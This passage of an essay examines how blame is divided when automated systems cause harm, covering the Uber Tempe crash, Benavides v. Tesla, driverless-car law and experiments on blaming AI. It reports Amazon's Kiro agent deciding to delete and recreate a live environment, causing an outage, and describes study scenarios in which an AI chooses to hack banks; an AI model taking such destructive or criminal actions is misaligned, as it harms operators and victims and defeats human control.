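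But the technology did not come out looking faultless, contrary to what Elish's theory predicts. The NTSB published the technology's defects in detail. Uber stopped all testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away. It made these changes almost two years before Vasquez was charged.

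It is also unclear whether blaming Vasquez saved Uber from prosecution. Polk cleared the company eighteen months before Vasquez was charged and gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the presence of a negligent driver influenced her decision.

Vasquez could have prevented the death by looking up, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But she could not change the job, which was poorly suited to people. The NTSB reviewed decades of research on tasks including air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are consistently very bad at watching an automated system for failures. They get worse as failures become rarer, because they come to trust the system. Vasquez was on her 73rd trip round the route, and the car had signaled her to take over only once that night.

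Google had seen the same thing in 2013, when it let employees commute in its self-driving cars. It told them to watch the road, but according to Wired they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no human driver. Uber could have learned from this and from its own eighteen phone violations.

The human-factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing this research and then naming Vasquez as the probable cause. He has a point, since a failure to be expected of almost anybody is weak evidence about the person in the seat. But he goes too far in saying that Uber escaped all liability, given the settlement. The research also explains a wandering mind better than streaming a television show. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes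 before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't have been the reason, though she may have learned from 72 uneventful trips to expect that nothing would happen.

Several changes would each probably have saved Herzberg, such as Vasquez watching the road or Uber leaving Volvo's automatic braking system on, so the causes alone do not divide the blame fairly. It is better to ask how much of the inattention came with the job. Suppose that a conscientious operator, alone on this route at night, would fail to watch the road 10 per cent of the time. Vasquez looked down 34 per cent of the time. On those figures, 10/34 of the risk, or 29 per cent, came from the job as Uber had designed it, and the other 71 per cent came from her breaking the rules.

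A prosecutor would assign all of that 71 per cent to Vasquez. I would split it between her and Uber, because Uber knew that operators broke this rule and had a camera pointed at her. An equal split leaves her with about 35 per cent of the blame. If a conscientious operator would lapse 20 per cent of the time, her share falls to about 21 per cent. The 10 and 20 per cent are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the software and brake faults, which were Uber's, and the parts played by Herzberg and Arizona. It seems about right to me to give Vasquez a quarter of the blame and Uber most of the rest.

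A civil jury can divide fault in percentages, as one did between Tesla and a driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, but a criminal court can only convict or acquit each defendant. A person with a quarter of the blame may still be guilty of endangerment. Probation was not a harsh sentence for what Vasquez did, but it was unfair that no court ever examined the decisions of the people who removed the second operator and the emergency braking.

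### Amazon's "user error"

In a more recent case, from December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro, an AI agent that writes and runs code, make changes to one of its systems. Kiro reportedly determined that it should "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Four people described the incident to the Financial Times. Employees also told the newspaper about an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

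Amazon replied that the December outage was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the outage had affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that the report of a second outage was false. It did not deny that Kiro was involved, but called this a coincidence, since a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo answered that an AI agent had caused the problem in this case, even if a person could have.

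Amazon's explanation is partly right, since Kiro could delete a live system only because somebody had given it too much access. But "user error" makes this sound like one engineer's slip. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had the same permissions as human operators, and Amazon did not require a second person to approve their changes. Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards, which suggests that it saw a weakness in its own procedures. Managers had also encouraged engineers to rely on these tools. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon had a target for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked adoption.

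The Kiro case fits Elish's theory better than Tempe does in one respect, because Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and so had a commercial reason to protect the tool's reputation by blaming the user. But the users were Amazon's own unnamed staff, and there is no report that it punished any of them. One disputed outage is also weak evidence that companies generally blame their workers when AI agents fail.

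## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault between driver and manufacturer

Unlike Uber, Tesla had to defend its decisions to a Miami jury after one of its cars killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019.

### The dropped phone

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S a few miles from his home. He had switched on Autopilot, a set of features that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

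On Card Sound Road, a largely unlit two-lane road, Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would no longer brake. Over the next 66 seconds, McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it, drove past a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

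The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact.

McGee never claimed to have been watching the road. He told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God," and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

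In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Tesla calls each lockout a strikeout. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. By the time of the crash, he had already had one strikeout on that trip and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

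### What Tesla built and what it promised

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla over three design features. Tesla warned in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers use the system on roads like Card Sound Road. Autopilot also did too little to keep drivers attentive, since it checked for hands on the wheel and a driver could reset a lockout in moments. And the car did nothing about obstacles it had detected.

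They also argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the video were staged, and a Tesla crashed during filming. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even an alien spaceship, and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. In the week of the crash he compared human drivers to elevator operators, whom nobody wants now that elevators run themselves. But he also said Tesla would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

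The evidence that these claims misled McGee himself was mixed. There was no evidence that he had seen the video, and he said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. He knew it was his job to stop at stop signs. But he said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and that he expected it to stop for a parked car. Before the trial, Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the two people McGee hit had not relied on anything Tesla said, but she let the claims over the design and the warnings go ahead.

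Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, he had overridden the cruise control with his foot, and any driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers ran the same stop sign without it. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash by blaming the driver, who had been drinking. But that driver was also the plaintiff, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders.

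Bloom did not let this defence end the case, because the law allows an injury to have more than one cause. She also thought Tesla was wrong to focus on the obvious danger of driving without looking, because a jury might find it less obvious that a car with Autopilot would fail to avoid a collision. She compared McGee to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but believes his first mate can handle the vessel.

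The plaintiffs' complaint about braking was probably their weakest. Tesla had designed the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one, and Tesla's expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that they could not have prevented the crash either. The complaint about roads was stronger. Cadillac already used geofencing, which uses a car's location to restrict a system to suitable roads, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) objected that no comparable car in 2019 had all the features that the plaintiffs' experts wanted, but that does not explain why Tesla left out geofencing when Cadillac had it.

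The 23 strikeouts were the best evidence against Tesla, which knew that McGee kept failing to supervise Autopilot and still kept giving it back to him. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling Autopilot's steering for a week after three lockouts. Given McGee's record, that would have kept it off for about seven of the thirteen weeks he had the car, unless he had started paying attention to avoid the penalty. Nobody can prove that such a rule would have led him to leave his phone on the floor that night.

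### From $129 million to $243 million

The eight jurors deliberated for less than a day in August 2025. They found that Autopilot had helped McGee take his eyes off the road and had failed to warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. They put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

According to Exlitem, a site that reports on jury verdicts, the jury valued Benavides's mother's losses at $35 million, her father's at $24 million and Angulo's at $70 million, a total of $129 million. Tesla owed 33 per cent of that, or $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total Tesla owed to $242.57 million.

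McGee's share of the losses was $86.43 million, more than almost any driver could pay. Fortune (2025) reported that he had already settled with both families. Under Florida law, they could not collect his share from Tesla. Without the punitive damages, the victims would therefore have received a third of their losses from Tesla, plus whatever McGee had agreed to pay.

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. In a case about a car's design, Florida allows them only if the manufacturer showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Tesla argued that a manufacturer could not have shown such disregard if its car met every industry standard. A Florida appeals court had agreed with Tesla earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about Autopilot. Bloom replied that the court in *Banner* had apparently seen no evidence that Tesla knew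 of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla even though it found the driver mainly responsible. But the fault percentages divide the blame for one crash, while the punitive award concerns how Tesla designed and marketed a system that it sold to many other drivers.

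Tesla has a better argument about the amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The punitive award is within the cap if compensation means the full $129 million, but exceeds it if compensation means only the $42.57 million that Tesla owes. Tesla also argues that the U.S. Constitution limits the punitive award to $42.57 million at most, and that the jury's $129 million estimate of the losses should be reduced to at most $69 million.

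| What the courts decide | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| The cap is three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages equal Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| No punitive damages, and losses of $69m | $22.8m | $0 | $22.8m |
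| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, refusing will have saved Tesla money only if it gets nearly all the punitive damages removed.

Tesla also asked for a new trial. It argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had inflamed the jury by citing Musk's predictions and other crashes, and by accusing Tesla of hiding data from McGee's car, although Bloom had earlier found no bad faith over the data. She ruled against Tesla in February 2026. According to Carrier Management (2026), she held that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

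Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that also supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending.

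### The driver in Gardena

Eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving another Model S with Autopilot on when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, but nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash.

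Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. The court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

That sum can't be compared with the much larger Florida verdict, because restitution in a criminal case mostly covers expenses such as funerals, while the Miami jury awarded damages for grief and pain. The families of the Gardena victims also sued Tesla and Riad separately.

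The more important difference is what each court could examine. The case against Riad was about what he did at the wheel. In Miami, lawyers could question where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot, what warnings it gave and what it knew about McGee's habits, and the jury concluded that Tesla's conduct met a standard that Florida's courts compare to the one for manslaughter. The jury needed only clear and convincing evidence, which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the verdict does not show that a prosecutor could have convicted the company. But it suggests that prosecuting only the driver can leave out much of the conduct that led to a crash.

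Neither Riad nor McGee was simply a moral crumple zone, since both could have braked. Requiring drivers to supervise is reasonable for a system like Autopilot, which still needs a driver, but it cannot work for a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police at a drink-driving checkpoint in San Bruno, California, stopped a car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It was a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. The officers couldn't write a ticket, and joked online that their citation books had no box for "robot". They reported the error to Waymo.

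Police could easily have issued a parking ticket, which goes to the registered owner. But a ticket for a moving violation goes to the driver, and California's rules did not yet provide for citing anyone in the driver's place.

California had already passed a law to deal with this, AB 1777, but it did not take effect until 1 July 2026. Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. California counts a company that fits a self-driving system to another company's vehicle as a manufacturer, so the notice for a Waymo taxi goes to Waymo and not to the carmaker.

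The notice carries no fine, but the company has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's operating permit. This probably suits the problem better than a ticket, since a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean nothing to Waymo. An illegal U-turn may also come from software that the whole fleet shares, and a department that sees every notice can spot a pattern that individual officers would miss. But if the department files the notices and does nothing, driverless cars will have more freedom to break traffic laws than human drivers do.

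Britain has gone further with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The regulator can fine this company, order it to fix a fault, or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, and the penalty is heavier if somebody dies.

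A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". This person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, so they would not have committed an offence if it ran a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. If a car has no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and enough time passes. Blame could then shift back to the human, since somebody who has been reading for an hour may not be ready to drive. To prevent this, the Act requires the car to make a clear request, give the user enough time to respond, and deal safely with a user who does nothing. Uber's car gave Vasquez almost no warning before the Tempe crash.

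Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. A family like Benavides's would not have to spend six years proving a software defect, though the insurer might have to do so to recover its money from the manufacturer.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The British government plans to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027, although it said in 2025 that it would bring small trials of driverless taxis and buses forward to 2026. Until a car is authorised, its driver has no immunity. The Act would not have protected McGee in any case, because Autopilot needed his supervision. It might have affected Tesla's advertising, since it criminalises marketing that is likely to mislead people into thinking a car can drive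 itself.

### Would liability cost lives?

Tesla argues that the verdict will make roads more dangerous. In its view, any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and manufacturers who have to pay damages when the reckless few crash will stop offering such features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls this an "innovation tax". The Chamber adds that the features the plaintiffs wanted also carry risks. For instance, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

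There is a serious economic argument against making the manufacturer pay a share of the damages. Suppose a feature prevents 100 deaths a year and leads careless drivers to cause 10, for a net saving of 90 lives. The manufacturer has to pay for its share of the 10 deaths but receives nothing from the 100 people it saved, who never find out. Buyers will pay something for a safer car, but not for the safety of strangers, so the company may withdraw a feature that does much more good than harm.

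But the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads and away from drivers who kept ignoring its warnings, not to withdraw it. Suppose those limits meant that Autopilot saved 95 lives instead of 100 but caused 2 deaths instead of 10. The net gain would rise from 90 lives to 93, and liability for the 10 deaths would give Tesla a reason to choose the better design. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for Autopilot. Musk once claimed it could have saved half a million people if every car had it, while the plaintiffs said Tesla's published safety figures misrepresented its accident rate. The federal road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

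The cost to Tesla also looks bearable. It delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, so a verdict of this size every year would add about $150 to the cost of each car, or about $27 without the punitive damages. The worry about innovation therefore applies much more to the punitive award than to the compensation. A company can insure against paying a third of the losses from a crash, but it is hard to plan for a jury that may add $200 million or nothing.

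Driverless taxis are a useful test because a company that runs them has no driver to take 67 per cent of the blame. In 2015, Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Waymo keeps expanding to new cities, and its own researchers report far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have. Liability has evidently not stopped Waymo, but Waymo belongs to Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world. A start-up with the same technology but without a rich parent company might not survive a single verdict like the one in Miami.

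## Experiments on whether people blame AI systems

The Miami jury divided the fault for Naibel Benavides's death between George McGee and Tesla. It could not assign any to Autopilot, because software cannot be a defendant. Some jurors may have wanted to, but a verdict does not show where they put that blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where such blame goes in an experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, in which people divided the fault once with the option of blaming an AI system and then again without it.

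### Taking the AI off the list

The researchers recruited 199 American graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had been careless, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then read two of four stories. In every story, somebody lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

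In one story, a shop owner and a restaurant owner share a web server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and tells it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that his neighbour's data is on the server too. The AI finds the server full and deletes old orders without asking, most of which belong to the shop. The shop owner had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another story, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The company trains its system on users' files unless they opt out, so strangers can later extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book. The remaining stories involve a scammer who plays a cloned voice to a frightened husband, and a man with a kidney condition who fasts on a friend's advice.

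In the first round, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. They blamed it mainly when it had plausibly done something wrong. About 40 per cent of readers blamed it for leaking the novel and 37 per cent for deleting the data, but only 16 per cent blamed it for the scam and 10 per cent for the fast. Nguyen and colleagues had written the last two stories so that nothing connected the AI's output to the harm.

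Participants disagreed about how separate an AI system is from the company behind it. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 20 per cent of the fault for leaking the novel and the company a larger share, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

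### Two measures of blame leakage

Blame leakage occurs when people learn that an AI system cannot be liable and shift blame from it to its user or victim instead of its deployer. Nguyen and colleagues measured it in two ways.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. Leakage is then the AI's share in the first round minus the rise in the deployer's share, which equals the combined rise in the victim's and user's shares. If the AI had 15 points and the deployer's share rises by only 7, 8 points have leaked.

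Under the proportional measure, the AI's share should be spread over the other three parties in proportion to the fault they already had. Each party's expected share is its first share × 100 / (100 − the AI's share). Leakage is how much the combined share of the victim and the user exceeds their combined expected share.

Three participants gave identical answers about the novel in the first round and then went different ways.

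| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 | | |
| Second round, participant 167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – | None | None |
| Second round, participant 099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – | 8 | None |
| Second round, participant 033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – | 25 | 17 |

Participant 033 raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, so the absolute leakage is 25. For the proportional measure, multiplying the first-round shares by 100/85 gives expected shares of 11.8 for the victim, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the user. The victim's final share was 13.2 points above the expected share and the user's was 3.8 above, so the proportional leakage is 17.

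The AI had only 15 points to lose, but the leakage is 25 on the absolute measure. The other 10 came from the deployer, whose share fell from 40 to 30. So this participant reassigned the AI's blame and also decided that the deployer was less at fault than they had first thought. Some of what both measures count as leakage may be changes of mind like this one.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 sets of answers, each set being one person's view of one story. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these, or 73 per cent: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. (The formula does not work for the two in which the AI had taken all the fault.)

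The better figure depends on what an AI system most resembles in law. If it is like an employee, the absolute measure is right, because under vicarious liability the employer takes on the employee's whole share. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64 per cent at fault. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, American courts usually divide the missing share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The comparison with an employee seems closer, since a deployer chooses what its AI may do, while a defendant does not choose to have a bankrupt co-defendant. But the researchers did not tell participants about vicarious liability, so someone like participant 099 may just not have known the rule, which a judge could easily explain.

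The 73 per cent is also based on only 97 sets of answers. Of these, 25 concerned the scam or the fast, where the deployer was not meant to have caused anything, so it was fair for a juror not to give the deployer the AI's share of the blame. Most participants never blamed the AI. Blame leaked in 18 per cent of all 389 valid sets of answers by the absolute measure and 7 per cent by the proportional one.

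### What a leak costs the victim

Suppose a court adopted participant 033's percentages and made each defendant pay only its own share. The novelist could collect $30,000 from the company and $45,000 from the editor. If the editor couldn't pay, the novelist would get $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had taken over the AI's share. Some American states follow contributory negligence, which bars victims from recovering anything if they were at all at fault. In those states, assigning even one percent of the blame to a blameless victim would cost the victim the whole $100,000.

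Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, a victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. The novelist could then get $75,000 from the company, even if the editor had no money. Such a rule in Florida would have helped Benavides's family, who could not collect McGee's share from Tesla. But it would not help when blame shifts to the victim, and the novelist would still be 15 points worse off than in the first round.

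The third round of the experiment tested the concern that jurors who understand joint liability will assign a little fault to an innocent company so that somebody can pay. The researchers taught some participants one of four rules under which a small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change the amount paid, and gave them a calculator that showed the result as they typed. Only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed the threshold where the amount changes, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned the rule. On average, answers shifted about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour.

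A few people do seem to have decided on the payout first and then chosen percentages of fault to produce it. One raised the company's fault from 10 per cent to 51, exactly the level at which it would owe everything, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story mentions no such promise. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50 per cent to 49, just enough for him to be paid, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

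This result supports the proposal, but the test was mild because the stories included no information about who had money. A juror deciding between a famous AI company and a penniless user would have a stronger reason to skew the figures.

### Who chose the crime

In those four stories, neither the user nor the company meant any harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a more sinister case, in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully.

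Participants' blame depended much more on who had chosen the crime than on who had wanted the money. When the user ordered the AI to make money by hacking banks, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking by itself, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores were almost the same, at 49 for the user and 73 for the AI, when the AI also chose the goal of making money, to increase its influence in society.

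Taken alone, the second and third versions look like evidence of a tendency to blame machines. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table compares the two experiments.

| Part in the story | Blame when a human plays it | Blame when an AI plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks banks on those orders | 87 | 47 |
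| Tells the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Is told to make money and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more in every row. Each row compares two groups recruited separately, with average ages of about 38 and 45, so small differences would mean little, but these are not small. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human. This fits the second row best, where the gap is largest, because a person ordered to rob a bank can refuse. It explains the last row less well, because there the AI chose the crime without being ordered to commit one, and people still gave it 20 points less blame than a human.

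Another of their experiments added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the losses, although it was far removed from the hacking. They blamed the user less than when the story left out the developer, most clearly where the user had only asked for money, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI stayed about the same.

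Participants rated each party separately, so they did not have to take points from the user to give them to the developer. Their view of the AI probably held steady because it still chose and carried out the hacking. The user had set the AI going, but the developer had done more to make that dangerous. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human changes only how people judge the other humans.

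Their last experiment casts doubt on this conclusion. It described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a software tool that carried it out. This added no new human, but blame of the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Perhaps a user with innocent intentions looks less important when the story has more actors. Either way, a user on trial alone would probably benefit if the jury heard about the developer.

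### Alone at the wheel, or sharing it

In two studies of car crashes, with 198 and 317 participants, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared blame for human drivers and automated cars. Some participants read about human drivers who made mistakes, and others read about automated cars making the same mistakes. Participants blamed the cars more, but only by a few points out of 100. The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. In the larger study, average blame was about 73 points for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones, whoever was driving.

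Participants in the study by Franklin and colleagues thought automated cars were more likely than human drivers to make mistakes. This counts against the explanation that people blamed the cars more because they had expected better of them. The researchers suggested instead that people hold machines to a higher standard before they will let them drive, but they did not test this directly.

The result reverses when a human and a machine share the car. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, described cars with a main driver and a backup who could override it. If the main driver was driving safely and the backup swerved into a pedestrian, people blamed the backup, whether it was human or machine. If the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the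 machine, and it made little difference which of the two was the main driver.

A car that failed in this way while doing all the driving itself got 76 points of blame. It got 60 when it had a human backup and 49 when it was the backup to a human driver. So people blame the machine less when a human could have prevented the crash. The stories that Franklin and colleagues used had no such person, which probably explains most of the conflict.

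In the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, too, a system failed and a human was not watching. Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases. The Miami jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, but it was not lenient with Tesla, which it ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. When Awad and colleagues rewrote the stories to look like newspaper articles, the gap between human and machine shrank to 11 points. In their best sample by far, a nationally representative one of 2,000 Americans, the gap was under 3 points. They count this as a successful replication, and the direction is the same, but a gap of 3 points in 100 would seldom change a verdict.

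Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* reports a much larger bias. Thirty people read sixteen accident reports, and in each the AI told the human to take over before the crash. They marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average was about the same when other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers, and only slightly higher, at 15, when they compared the driver with the company. Avery calls this "fumble bias", after a player dropping a ball handed over by a teammate. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict this bias.

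Much of the tendency to blame the human may not be bias. In some of the reports, the human had been driving for half an hour or more when the crash happened, and it is reasonable to blame the person who was driving. There was also no comparison with cases where one human hands the wheel to another.

Avery's second experiment included such a comparison. A judge set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, for a young Black man who then spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Half of the 130 participants read that an AI had recommended the figure, and half that a human expert had. On the same kind of scale, where 50 means equal fault, the average was 38 with the AI and 47 with the expert. That 9-point difference is a fairer estimate of the bias than the 37-point gap between the crash story ratings and 50.

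Avery thinks people spare the AI because they doubt it can make moral judgements. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more of the fault to parties they rated higher. When Avery explained to another group how handoffs put the human at a disadvantage, the average moved to 49, which is almost equal fault. The explanation came close to giving participants the answer, but an expert witness could tell a jury the same thing. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* likewise argues that anyone assigning blame should consider how supervising a machine impairs a driver.

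### The effect of the answer sheet

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its 1,300 resident physicians out of its first round of Covid vaccinations, and its leaders blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Joo (2024) introduces *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with this case and asks whether an AI makes a better scapegoat if it seems to have a mind.

In one of Joo's experiments, 101 people read about a video service whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was described as being called Tony, able to make intentional decisions and fond of playing the guitar. Participants divided responsibility among five parties. They gave Tony 10.2 per cent and the nameless AI 5.8 per cent, while the company's share was 23.2 per cent when the AI was Tony and 29.5 per cent when it was nameless. This looks like scapegoating, but the statistics are weak. Joo used one-sided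 tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and neither result would have passed the usual two-sided test.

In another experiment, people rated each party separately from 1 to 7. Human traits again raised the AI's score, from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's score also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though that increase could be chance. So the company benefited from Tony only when the shares had to add up to 100. With a fixed total, any point given to the AI has to be taken from another party, even if the participant's view of that party hasn't changed.

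The same arithmetic affects the other experiments. In the one by Nguyen and colleagues, removing the AI forced participants to raise somebody's share. Real juries that divide fault face the same constraint, so the design is realistic, but a higher share for the victim does not necessarily mean that participants judged the victim more harshly. On Avery's scale, a participant who thinks both parties entirely at fault and one who thinks neither did much wrong would both mark 50. Carro and Lagnado's separate ratings avoid these problems, but they do not show how a jury would divide the damages.

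Participants' answers depend at least as much on which culprits are listed. When Joo also listed programmers, a company and the government in stories based on real incidents, the AI got only 8 per cent of the responsibility, the smallest share of the four. If the list omits the maker, people may use "the AI" to mean the maker. Awad and colleagues suspected something like this because participants gave similar ratings to a car and the company that made it. Carro and Lagnado's first experiments listed only a user and an AI, so some of the AI's 74 points may have been meant for the developer. However, the AI's score did not fall when the list included the developer.

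Putting the AI on the list may also prompt people to blame it. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about chatbots. Only about a third mentioned bad behaviour in response to general questions, but interviewees readily discussed it once Banks asked about it. The choice of word in the question seems to matter less. Avery asked 35 people about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause, and got much the same answer each time.

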